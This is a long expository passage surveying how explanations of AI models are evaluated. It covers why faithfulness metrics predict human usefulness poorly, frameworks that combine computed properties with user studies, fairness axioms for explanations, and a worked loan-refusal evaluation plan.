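Language models can also predict how people rate an explanation. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* tested this on the 30 counterfactuals that Domnich and colleagues later analysed. When the models had to choose between three rating levels, their accuracy was at most 63% without training on people's ratings and reached 85% with it. A developer could use such a model to discard suggestions that most people would find absurd. But even a model that predicted the ratings perfectly would have the same weaknesses as the ratings.

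## Why formal properties predict usefulness poorly

When researchers have compared formal scores with how well people perform using an explanation, the scores have usually been a poor guide. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and concluded that researchers cannot infer a map's usefulness from automated metrics. There are at least seven possible reasons, which call for different remedies, and several may apply to the same study. For example, a better metric would help if the problem were measurement, but not if the explanation lacked something the person needed.

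### The property leaves out the person and the task

Faithfulness depends on the explanation and the model, while usefulness also depends on who reads the explanation and what they have to do. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer needs to know how the car interpreted its sensor readings, a passenger wants to know that it swerved to save a life, and a court needs to know which rules led to the damage. All three explanations can be faithful, but each may be useless to the other two readers.

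Under US credit law, a lender that refuses an applicant must give notice of the "principal reasons". One purpose of these notices is to help people improve their applications. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* explains, the official guidance requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that gives "length of employment" as a reason can therefore be faithful without telling the applicant how many more years would be enough.

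If this is why scores predict usefulness poorly, the most useful explanation should change with the task while the scores stay the same. Colin and colleagues found some sign of this with the plain gradient, and Müller's review has broader evidence. Saliency maps usually helped people judge the AI, for example by predicting its output, only when the AI was wrong, and usually helped people classify the image themselves only when the AI was right. The choice of explanation method made surprisingly little difference. But the studies differed in more than their tasks, and Müller included them regardless of quality.

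Researchers can also build a task into the property. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This definition makes faithful explanations useful, but only for that kind of prediction, and the score still depends on which questions the observer is given. In an example they cite, a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and an observer has to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The answer depends on what the model has learned about dollar bills, which the explanation did not cover.

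### The format lacks something the task needs

A saliency map shows which regions of an image a model relied on, but doesn't identify what in those regions mattered. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that maps helped people learn some of the image features a network was sensitive to, but helped very little in predicting its output for new images. Predicting the output also requires knowing how the features combine. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues describes an extreme case, in which information is missing from the attributions and no reader could recover it.

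*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested maps on networks that could recognise a photograph either from its content or from a caption printed on it. Fifty crowd workers used the maps to judge which of the two the network relied on more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It is unclear whether the workers misread accurate maps or the maps were wrong, but faulty maps are a real possibility because whenever one of the two kinds of map led workers to the right answer, the other did not.

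An experimenter can test whether the format makes an explanation less useful by presenting the same content in another form. If people then do better, faithfulness cannot be the reason, because it has not changed. In the maze experiments, highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance, but listing the same route as directions did not. Training a simulated agent on the explanations, as in SimEvals, can help show whether they lack the necessary information or are just hard to read.

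### People add their own beliefs

The effect of an explanation also depends on what the reader already believes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, set this out formally with three functions of an input x:

- f(x) is the right answer.
- g(x) is the model's answer.
- z(x) is 1 if the model is wrong, meaning f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 if it is right.

A person's estimate of each function depends on their beliefs about the task, H. The explanation, E, comes from the model g alone.

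Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation can help people guess a model's answer when they cannot see it. They also prove that once people can see the answer, an explanation cannot improve their judgement of the right answer, or of whether the model is wrong, unless they have relevant beliefs about the task. The proof assumes that the model's answer is already the best it can provide, so the explanation adds no information about the right answer. Someone who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than copy the model.

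In their example, an alien who cannot read human languages has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of letters to the sports category, but it still cannot tell whether the article is about sport.

The result about errors is too strong for some practical cases. A confidence score also comes from the model alone, but the alien could use it to identify answers that were less likely to be right, though not to find the right ones.

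A faithful explanation can help or mislead people, depending on what they believe. A model that detects fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. Most people shown this explanation would consider the word irrelevant and might conclude that the model was wrong. But the fakes in this dataset came from crowd workers writing about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street. Someone who worked this out would learn something true about fake reviews from the same explanation.

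Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants saw the person's age and education, a simulated model's answer and the feature it supposedly relied on. For one group, the researchers replaced the feature names with "A" and "B". This group agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the group that saw the real names. The researchers designed half of the answers to contradict common beliefs about income, so we can't infer much about ordinary models from the size of this gap.

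The table shows the results for the 70 people who saw the real names and believed that income rises with both features and that education matters more.

| Model's answer | Highlighted feature | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fits their beliefs | Education | 90.7% |
| Fits their beliefs | Age | 83.6% |
| Contradicts their beliefs | Age | 25.0% |
| Contradicts their beliefs | Education | 22.1% |

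When the answer fitted people's beliefs, changing the explanation changed agreement by 7 points. Changing the answer changed it by about 60 points. Beliefs therefore affected how people used the explanation, but mainly affected whether they accepted the answer. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether anyone made better decisions.

Hiding feature names is a good way to test this cause more generally, because it leaves the explanation's faithfulness unchanged but stops people from applying most of the beliefs they would otherwise bring to it.

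### People cannot check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. It compares two explanations that highlight text. One supports an answer about where Albert Einstein was born by highlighting a sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm, so the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. The other supports classifying a film review as positive by highlighting praise for the special effects, although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted praise may be exactly what led the model to its classification, but the reader still has to read the whole review to check whether it is right.

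Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, they judged that people could use the explanation to check the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to achieve this without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations let people check the AI's answer, and the study results were already public. Researchers who don't know the results should repeat the classification. The standard of success is also high, because an explanation can be useful even if the person and the AI together do no better than the AI alone.

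One of Fok and Weld's predictions would be a fairer test. Suppose an AI has to say which of three exits from a maze is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to the chosen exit would help little, because people would still have to find the other two routes to check the answer, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits would help. Both drawings could be equally faithful and have the same format, so a difference in how much they help would suggest that the cause is how easily people can check the answer.

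Some answers cannot be verified in advance, whatever explanation comes with them. Two borrowers may submit identical applications, and one may repay the loan while the other defaults. So even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model's prediction may add little to a loan officer's decision.

### The metric measures its property badly

A property might matter to people even if its metric does not predict their performance. Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions:

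- Two models that always make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions about similar inputs has reasoned similarly.
- Each part of the input contributes independently of the others.

All three assumptions can fail. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* to the second, that matching answers imply matching reasoning. A yes-or-no model gives two inputs the same answer half the time even if its reasoning is random, so matching answers are weak evidence of matching reasoning. A stability metric may therefore give a low score to an explanation that correctly reflects a change in reasoning. The third assumption, that each factor contributes independently, is false for a bank that refuses anyone who has a low income or wants a large loan, because the effect of each factor depends on the other.

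Ju and colleagues also compared three attribution methods on film reviews, and each did best on the test that most resembled its own calculation. One did best when the researchers deleted words, another when they replaced words with likely alternatives, and the third when they blanked out the words it ranked as unimportant.

Human annotations are no better as a standard. When Ju and colleagues removed the question from a reading-comprehension test, their model gave the same answer 64% of the time. People need the question, so a faithful explanation of many of those answers would differ from human annotations.

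*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested how consistently metrics ranked saliency methods across 10,000 small photographs. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if it is random. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. One metric, which altered the least relevant pixels first, ranked an edge detector that ignored the network among the two best methods. The study covered only one network, so the metrics may be more reliable on others.

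Metrics probably predict forward simulation poorly in part because they measure faithfulness badly. If so, people should predict the AI better with more faithful explanations when researchers know the faithfulness without having to estimate it. Baer and colleagues controlled how faithful their heatmaps were, and people predicted the AI better with the more faithful ones.

### The explanations differ too little

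A metric cannot predict differences in usefulness among explanations that are all about equally useful. A similar problem arises when usefulness depends on the metric only within a certain range. Suppose explanations become more useful as faithfulness rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but changes outside that range make no difference. A study of methods that score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 will find no relation between faithfulness and usefulness, and neither will a study of methods that score 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

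The alpha of 0.48 in Tomsett and colleagues' results came from a comparison that included the edge detector. Without the edge detector, the same metric's alpha fell to 0.37, because the remaining methods were harder to tell apart. A metric may therefore be good enough to rule out a very bad method but not to choose between two reasonable ones.

Experimenters can test whether a lack of variety among explanations is to blame by including explanations that range from random to nearly perfect. In studies that included the bottom of this range, fraud analysts decided about as well with random features as with SHAP, and lay people judged ImageNet labels about as well with placebo heatmaps as with Grad-CAM. A lack of variety cannot account for those results, unless even the real explanations fell below the quality needed to help people.

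### Noise hides the relation

Both the metric and the measure of human performance contain random error. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula for the effect of unreliability on a correlation, which it credits to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2).

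Suppose a faithfulness metric has a reliability of 0.5 and people's accuracy on each explanation has a reliability of 0.4. Even if the two were perfectly related, their measured correlation would be √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.45. A true correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.27, and a study would need about 105 explanations for an 80% chance of detecting it. Most of the studies that compared whole methods had between three and seven data points.

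Noise also shrinks the measured differences between groups. If two explanation methods truly differ by half a standard deviation, a performance measure with a reliability of 0.4 will show a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

Asking more people about each explanation reduces the noise. If one person's answer has reliability ρ, the average of k people's answers has reliability

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

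With ρ = 0.25, two people per image give a reliability of 0.4 and ten give 0.77. In the example above, ten people per image would raise the highest possible correlation from 0.45 to 0.62.

Researchers can use the same idea to tell noise from a true absence of a relation. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* took pairs of psychological measures and repeatedly recalculated their correlations from smaller samples of the data. Lower reliability tended to shrink the correlations. A study of explanations could instead add participants. The correlation should grow if noise was hiding a relation and stay near zero if there is none.

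Correcting the observed correlation by dividing it by the square root in Spearman's formula works badly with realistic amounts of data. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ran from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

Noise is a good explanation for weak correlations in studies with only a few answers per image, but a weaker one for *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, which had about 24 people rate each explanation. Even if one person's ratings had a reliability of only 0.1, the average of 24 would have a reliability of 0.73. Noise also pulls correlations towards zero, so it cannot explain correlations that consistently have the wrong sign. Kares and colleagues reported several of these,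 but their analysis was too weak to establish them.

### Whether faithfulness is necessary

Faithfulness could be necessary for usefulness without being sufficient, so a poor correlation between the two does not show that faithfulness is unimportant. According to Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) in *Why do explanations fail?*, a successful explanation needs an accurate prediction, a faithful account that meets the user's needs, and a user who understands it. They recommend testing faithfulness first. Developers can do this without users, and a passed test rules out unfaithfulness as a cause if the explanation later fails.

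If success requires several things, each one alone will predict it only weakly. Suppose half of all explanations are faithful, a fifth of the faithful ones are useful, and none of the unfaithful ones are useful. Faithfulness is then necessary for usefulness, but the correlation between them is only 0.33. With the reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 from the earlier example, a study would measure a correlation of about 0.15.

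A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe a network's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the two models could develop a private code, in which case the reconstruction would be accurate but nobody could understand the description.

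Jacovi and Goldberg give another reason to keep formal tests: human approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. The judge would believe the prediction was based on the reasons given, and nothing in the explanation would reveal the mistake. Asking more judges would not help. Good decisions do not establish faithfulness either, as their example of gibberish explanations beside wrong answers showed.

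But that example also counts against the claim that faithfulness is necessary, because the unfaithful explanations led to better decisions. Fok and Weld argue against that claim too, noting that people often reach an answer by intuition and then construct a careful argument for it. The argument does not describe how they found the answer, but others can still check it. Similarly, an AI might choose an exit from a maze by some obscure pattern and then draw a valid route to it. The drawing would be unfaithful but still helpful. Conversely, a list of all the weights in a large linear model is faithful but too long for anyone to use as a check.

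This reply is convincing for single decisions whose answers people can check. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help someone learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses over time. Their reply also does not apply when the user needs to know about the model itself. US lenders have to state their reasons partly to discourage discrimination. If a model refuses an applicant because of their race, a notice that cites high debt hides the discrimination the law is meant to expose, even if the applicant can confirm the debt and it could justify a refusal.

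Even auditors and developers who need faithful explanations cannot require perfect faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", because any explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong about some inputs. They ask researchers to work out when a method is faithful enough to be useful, perhaps only for certain tasks or kinds of input. Formal tests alone cannot set that standard, because researchers also have to measure how much unfaithfulness an auditor or developer can tolerate before reaching the wrong conclusion.

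## Frameworks that combine properties and user studies

Several frameworks describe how researchers could combine property checks and user studies. In some, researchers use experiments with people to decide which computed metrics are worth using, while in others, evidence from people is one of several requirements.

### Human validation first

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted most computed proxies to be validated on people before use. They proposed building a large table to find out which properties matter. Each row would be a real task, each column an explanation method, and each cell a measure of how well people did the task with that method. For example, one cell might record how much a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30.

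An algorithm would then look for a few hidden factors that account for the results. In the simplest version,

Performance on task i with method j ≈ Σₖ tᵢₖ mⱼₖ,

where tᵢₖ is how much task i depends on factor k and mⱼₖ is how much of that factor method j provides. Suppose the first factor turns out to be speed of reading and the second detail. A loan officer with two minutes per application might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and an auditor with a week might have 0.1 and 0.9. If a three-line rule provides 0.9 of the first factor and 0.3 of the second, its predicted performance is 0.78 for the officer and 0.36 for the auditor. Researchers could make the same prediction for combinations that nobody has tested.

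The algorithm would return only numbers, so researchers would have to guess what the factors mean. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest some candidates, including the user's expertise, the time available and the number of separate ideas in the explanation. Researchers could test these guesses in cheaper experiments on simplified tasks.

Doshi-Velez and Kim did not build the table, which they expected to be expensive because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. Colin and colleagues' Utility results resemble a small piece of it, covering three tasks and six methods with lay participants. These 18 results are far too few to identify factors, since a model with two factors would need 18 numbers to describe them.

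If a proxy and a user study disagree in this framework, the user study's result takes precedence, because the proxy is only a substitute for it. It is less clear how far a validated proxy carries over to new tasks. A small decision tree that helps doctors may not help loan officers. The table is meant to predict whether it will, but nobody has filled it in.

In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) propose that users specify the kind of explanation they want, and that the designer then either builds a method that produces it or shows that this is impossible. A chemist, for example, might want to know which part of a molecule accounts for a network's classification. Naik and Turán assume that people will understand an explanation in the form they asked for. This assumption needs its own test, because people's preferences among explanations have often not matched how well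 they perform with them.

### Both kinds of evidence on one list

In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) proposed a standard form for assessing explanation methods. Its usability requirements include brevity, coverage, interactivity, fit with what the user already knows, and usefulness for taking action. Researchers can compute a score for coverage, but an explanation's novelty depends on what the user already knew. A completed form can show a good score for one property and a bad result for another, but the reader has to decide which matters more.

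Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a shorter list for the US standards agency NIST:

- *Explanation*: the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended readers understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output, which is faithfulness under another name.
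- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

An explainable system should follow all four. A clear letter with the wrong reasons would fail on accuracy, and a correct list of 200 model weights would not be meaningful to most applicants.

Phillips and colleagues expect these two principles to conflict, because the detail that makes an explanation accurate can also make it hard to follow. They address this by adjusting the level of detail to the audience, much as a neuroscientist describes a finding differently to a colleague and to a student. This works when the short version is incomplete but correct, though not when a correct number leads people to the wrong conclusion. In Kumar and colleagues' example, a feature has a large positive attribution, yet raising it lowers the score.

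The NIST report assesses how well people's own explanations follow its principles, to provide a baseline for AI systems. It presents the principles as a guide to future measurement and says that ways of measuring both accuracy and meaningfulness are still being developed. It therefore leaves open which computed score, if any, could serve as a proxy for a reader's understanding.

### Choosing properties by use

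In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience to find out which properties matter for which purpose. Both groups rated the importance of 12 properties, many of them taken from Sokol and Flach's form, on a five-point scale. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loan approval or medical diagnosis, and up to six reasons for wanting an explanation. The crowd workers considered five of those reasons for an AI that helps with personal investments. The table gives the combined averages for nine of the properties and three of the reasons.

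| Property | Assessing what the AI can do | Making a decision | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| States the explanation's own limits | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Shows the AI's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Stability | 4.06 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Helps the user act | 3.78 | 3.97 | 3.34 |
| Tailored to the user | 3.94 | 3.58 | 2.87 |
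| Compactness | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |
| Coverage | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

Faithfulness was clearly the most important property for auditing, and coverage mattered much more for auditing than for decisions. For assessing what an AI can do, people put more weight on ease of understanding. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between applications, but with only about seven experts per application, the survey could have detected only large differences.

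The experts' priorities varied significantly with the reason for wanting an explanation (p = 0.038), although the reported test statistic would give a much smaller p-value. Experts and crowd workers also disagreed about some properties. Across all the reasons, crowd workers rated tailoring to the user 3.88 on average, compared with 3.14 for the experts.

The AI's uncertainty and the explanation's limits are two of the three highest-rated properties for decisions, but current metrics largely omit both. Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation communicates uncertainty, and VXAI later dropped the corresponding property from Co-12. The high rating for uncertainty fits the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which adding explanations to a confidence score produced no measurable benefit.

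Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to set weights. If s_c is an explanation method's score on property c and w_c is the weight of that property for a given use, then

Score for that use = Σ w_c s_c / Σ w_c.

A low score would be a warning against using the method for that purpose. The framework does not specify how to turn ratings into weights, and using the average ratings directly would work badly because faithfulness would make up only 10.6% of the score for auditing. An explanation with no faithfulness and full marks for the other 11 properties would score 0.89. An auditor would do better to set a minimum for faithfulness before adding up the weighted scores.

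Nobody in the surveys used an explanation to do a task, so the ratings do not validate any metric. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that opinions may not match behaviour. As a rough check, they argue that explanations based on examples would score well for decisions and poorly for auditing, consistent with earlier studies. But examples can also make decisions worse, as they did when people judged labels for dog breeds in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. The weights settle conflicts between properties, but the scheme has no rule for a method that has a high weighted score and fails to help people.

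### Properties as hypotheses

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose "task-grounded objective evaluation", which starts from a task someone has to do. Researchers hypothesize that a property such as stability or sparsity helps with this task, then test the hypothesis in a study with people. If a metric for the property predicts how well people do, researchers can use it for that task as a cheaper complement to further user studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted validated proxies, but they discussed validating whole classes of model, such as decision trees. In task-grounded evaluation, the validation covers only one task, so a metric that works for debugging needs new evidence before researchers use it for loan decisions.

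The paper does not report a trial of the method. It cites HIVE, the study by Kim and colleagues, as a useful example of such work. In that study, localization scores predicted people's answers poorly, so the hypothesis would have failed for those tasks.

A metric that fails in this way should be dropped for the task, though Moshkovitz and colleagues do not specify how strong the relation has to be. They also consider faithfulness a requirement in most cases, rather than only a hypothesis, with exceptions such as when a user only wants to know whether to rely on an output. So a poor faithfulness score could presumably rule out an explanation that had helped people.

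Current practice is far from this, judging by their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners. When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, 15 said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks, 12 had used a quantitative metric and four had run a user study (respondents could give several answers). The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, measures plausibility. Eight respondents had not checked, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

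Respondents had mostly chosen methods for convenience. Eighteen cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous research. Even so, 26 said that the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that these metrics matter for their work. That may be true, but no respondent gave this reason in the reported answers, and 24 of the 34 respondents worked in academia.

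*Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing a chain of hypotheses at once. It draws on 29 papers to collect computed properties, user measures and possible links between them. For example, a longer explanation may require more mental effort, which may make it harder to understand. A structural equation model estimates several such links together from one user study. If an extra line raises effort by *a* points and each point of effort lowers understanding by *b* points, the extra line lowers understanding by *ab* points by increasing effort.

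This could help explain why a metric fails to predict performance. For example, greater coverage might improve understanding directly but also make the explanation longer, and the two effects could cancel out. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues took some links from earlier studies and inferred others from the definitions of the properties, so the links are starting points for research. A model that fits the data would not prove that every link is causal, because an experimenter can randomly assign the length of an explanation but not how much effort people feel they are making.

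### Equal understanding as an axiom

An explanation can help people on average and still fail one group of them. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two loan applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The model approves both but counts debt more heavily against one of them. The outcomes are equal, but the reasons are not. Popoola and Sheppard propose five axioms for fair explanations:

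| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Process consistency | Similar people from different groups get similar explanations. |
| Counterfactual stability | Changing only a person's group leaves the explanation almost unchanged. |
| Distributional parity | The overall distribution of explanations is similar for each group. |
| Actionability symmetry | Acting on the explanations costs each group about the same on average. |
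| Epistemic accessibility | People in every group are equally able to understand, contest and act on the explanation. |

Researchers can compute approximate scores for the first four, but a good score can be misleading. The usual test of counterfactual stability changes the person's group and keeps everything else the same. A bank's model that does not use ethnicity as an input would pass automatically, even if it used postcode as a stand-in.

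Epistemic accessibility does not state an exact condition, so it is not strictly an axiom, but including it means that a system cannot satisfy the whole set without evidence from people. Popoola and Sheppard found no existing metric for it, and argue that two groups can receive statistically identical explanations but differ in how well they understand them. The axiom also requires that recipients can understand the explanation, since equal test scores could mean that nobody did.

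One framework is a six-step audit. The first four steps compare outcomes between groups, compare explanations, change each person's group, and compare how hard it is to act on the explanations. The fifth repeats the checks on later or different data. The sixth is a user study with people from the affected groups, which measures whether they can identify the main reason for a decision, whether they know how to contest it, and how fair it seems to them.

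Popoola and Sheppard propose the audit but do not report carrying it out. The computed steps test different axioms from the user study, so they cannot stand in for it. An explanation that passes the first five steps still fails if people in one group cannot understand it, in which case Popoola and Sheppard suggest rewriting it with the help of those affected. However, they set only the first four steps as a minimum for every system and recommend the user study for high-stakes decisions, so many audits could end without any evidence on the fifth axiom.

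The user study would also have to be large. If 70% of one group and 60% of another can identify the main reason for a decision, a study that asks each person about one decision needs roughly 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### An evaluation plan for the loan refusal

The bank from the first example could test its table of feature attributions with task-grounded evaluation. The study results in this plan are invented.

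The user is a refused applicant who wants to apply again in six months. The task is to decide whether cutting debt by $2,000 or raising income by $3,000 would improve the score more. The bank can find the right answer by running its model on both changed applications.

*Candidate property.* A useful explanation should favour the change that the model rewards more. The bank's table gives income −0.25 and debt −0.15, so an applicant would probably choose to raise income. If the score would improve more from cutting debt, the table is wrong for this applicant. Over many refused applications,

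Change accuracy = (cases in which the table favours the better change) / (all cases).

This is a narrow kind of faithfulness, and completeness does not guarantee it.

*Human validation.* The bank recruits recent credit applicants and randomly assigns each to one of four versions of the refusal letter. One has no explanation, one has a placebo table of random numbers, and two have tables with different levels of change accuracy. To make the less accurate tables, the researchers swap the income and debt numbers in some letters, which leaves the format unchanged. Each person judges 20 cases.

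The bank decides in advance that the explanation must raise people's accuracy by at least 10 percentage points compared with no explanation. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size requires about 63 people per group, or 252 in total. Suppose the results are:

| Letter | Change accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | 58% |
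| Placebo table | 50% | 55% |
| Less accurate table | 70% | 62% |
| More accurate table | 90% | 74% |

People do better with more accurate tables, and the best table raises their accuracy by 16 points, so the results are consistent with the hypothesis. If the relation is linear between the last two rows, the required 10-point gain corresponds to a change accuracy of 80%. The swapped tables are artificial, so the bank should also test tables from several real explanation methods and check whether those with higher change accuracy help people more.

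Each time the bank retrains its model, it computes change accuracy on 1,000 recent refusals. The margin of error for this sample size is about 2.5 points, so the bank sets its pass mark at 83%. It repeats the user study if it redesigns the letter or starts choosing explanations for their high change accuracy, because either change could break the link between the metric and people's choices.

The results could also have conflicted. If people had done no better with the most accurate table than with the placebo, the table would have contained the right information in a form they could not use. The bank would then have needed to try another format, such as a sentence naming the better change, and to stop using the metric for this task if that failed too. If people had done well with every version, including the letter with no explanation, that would probably have meant they already knew which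 change would help.

A US lender also has to give its real reasons, so the bank would need a separate faithfulness check for the notice, whatever the user study finds.
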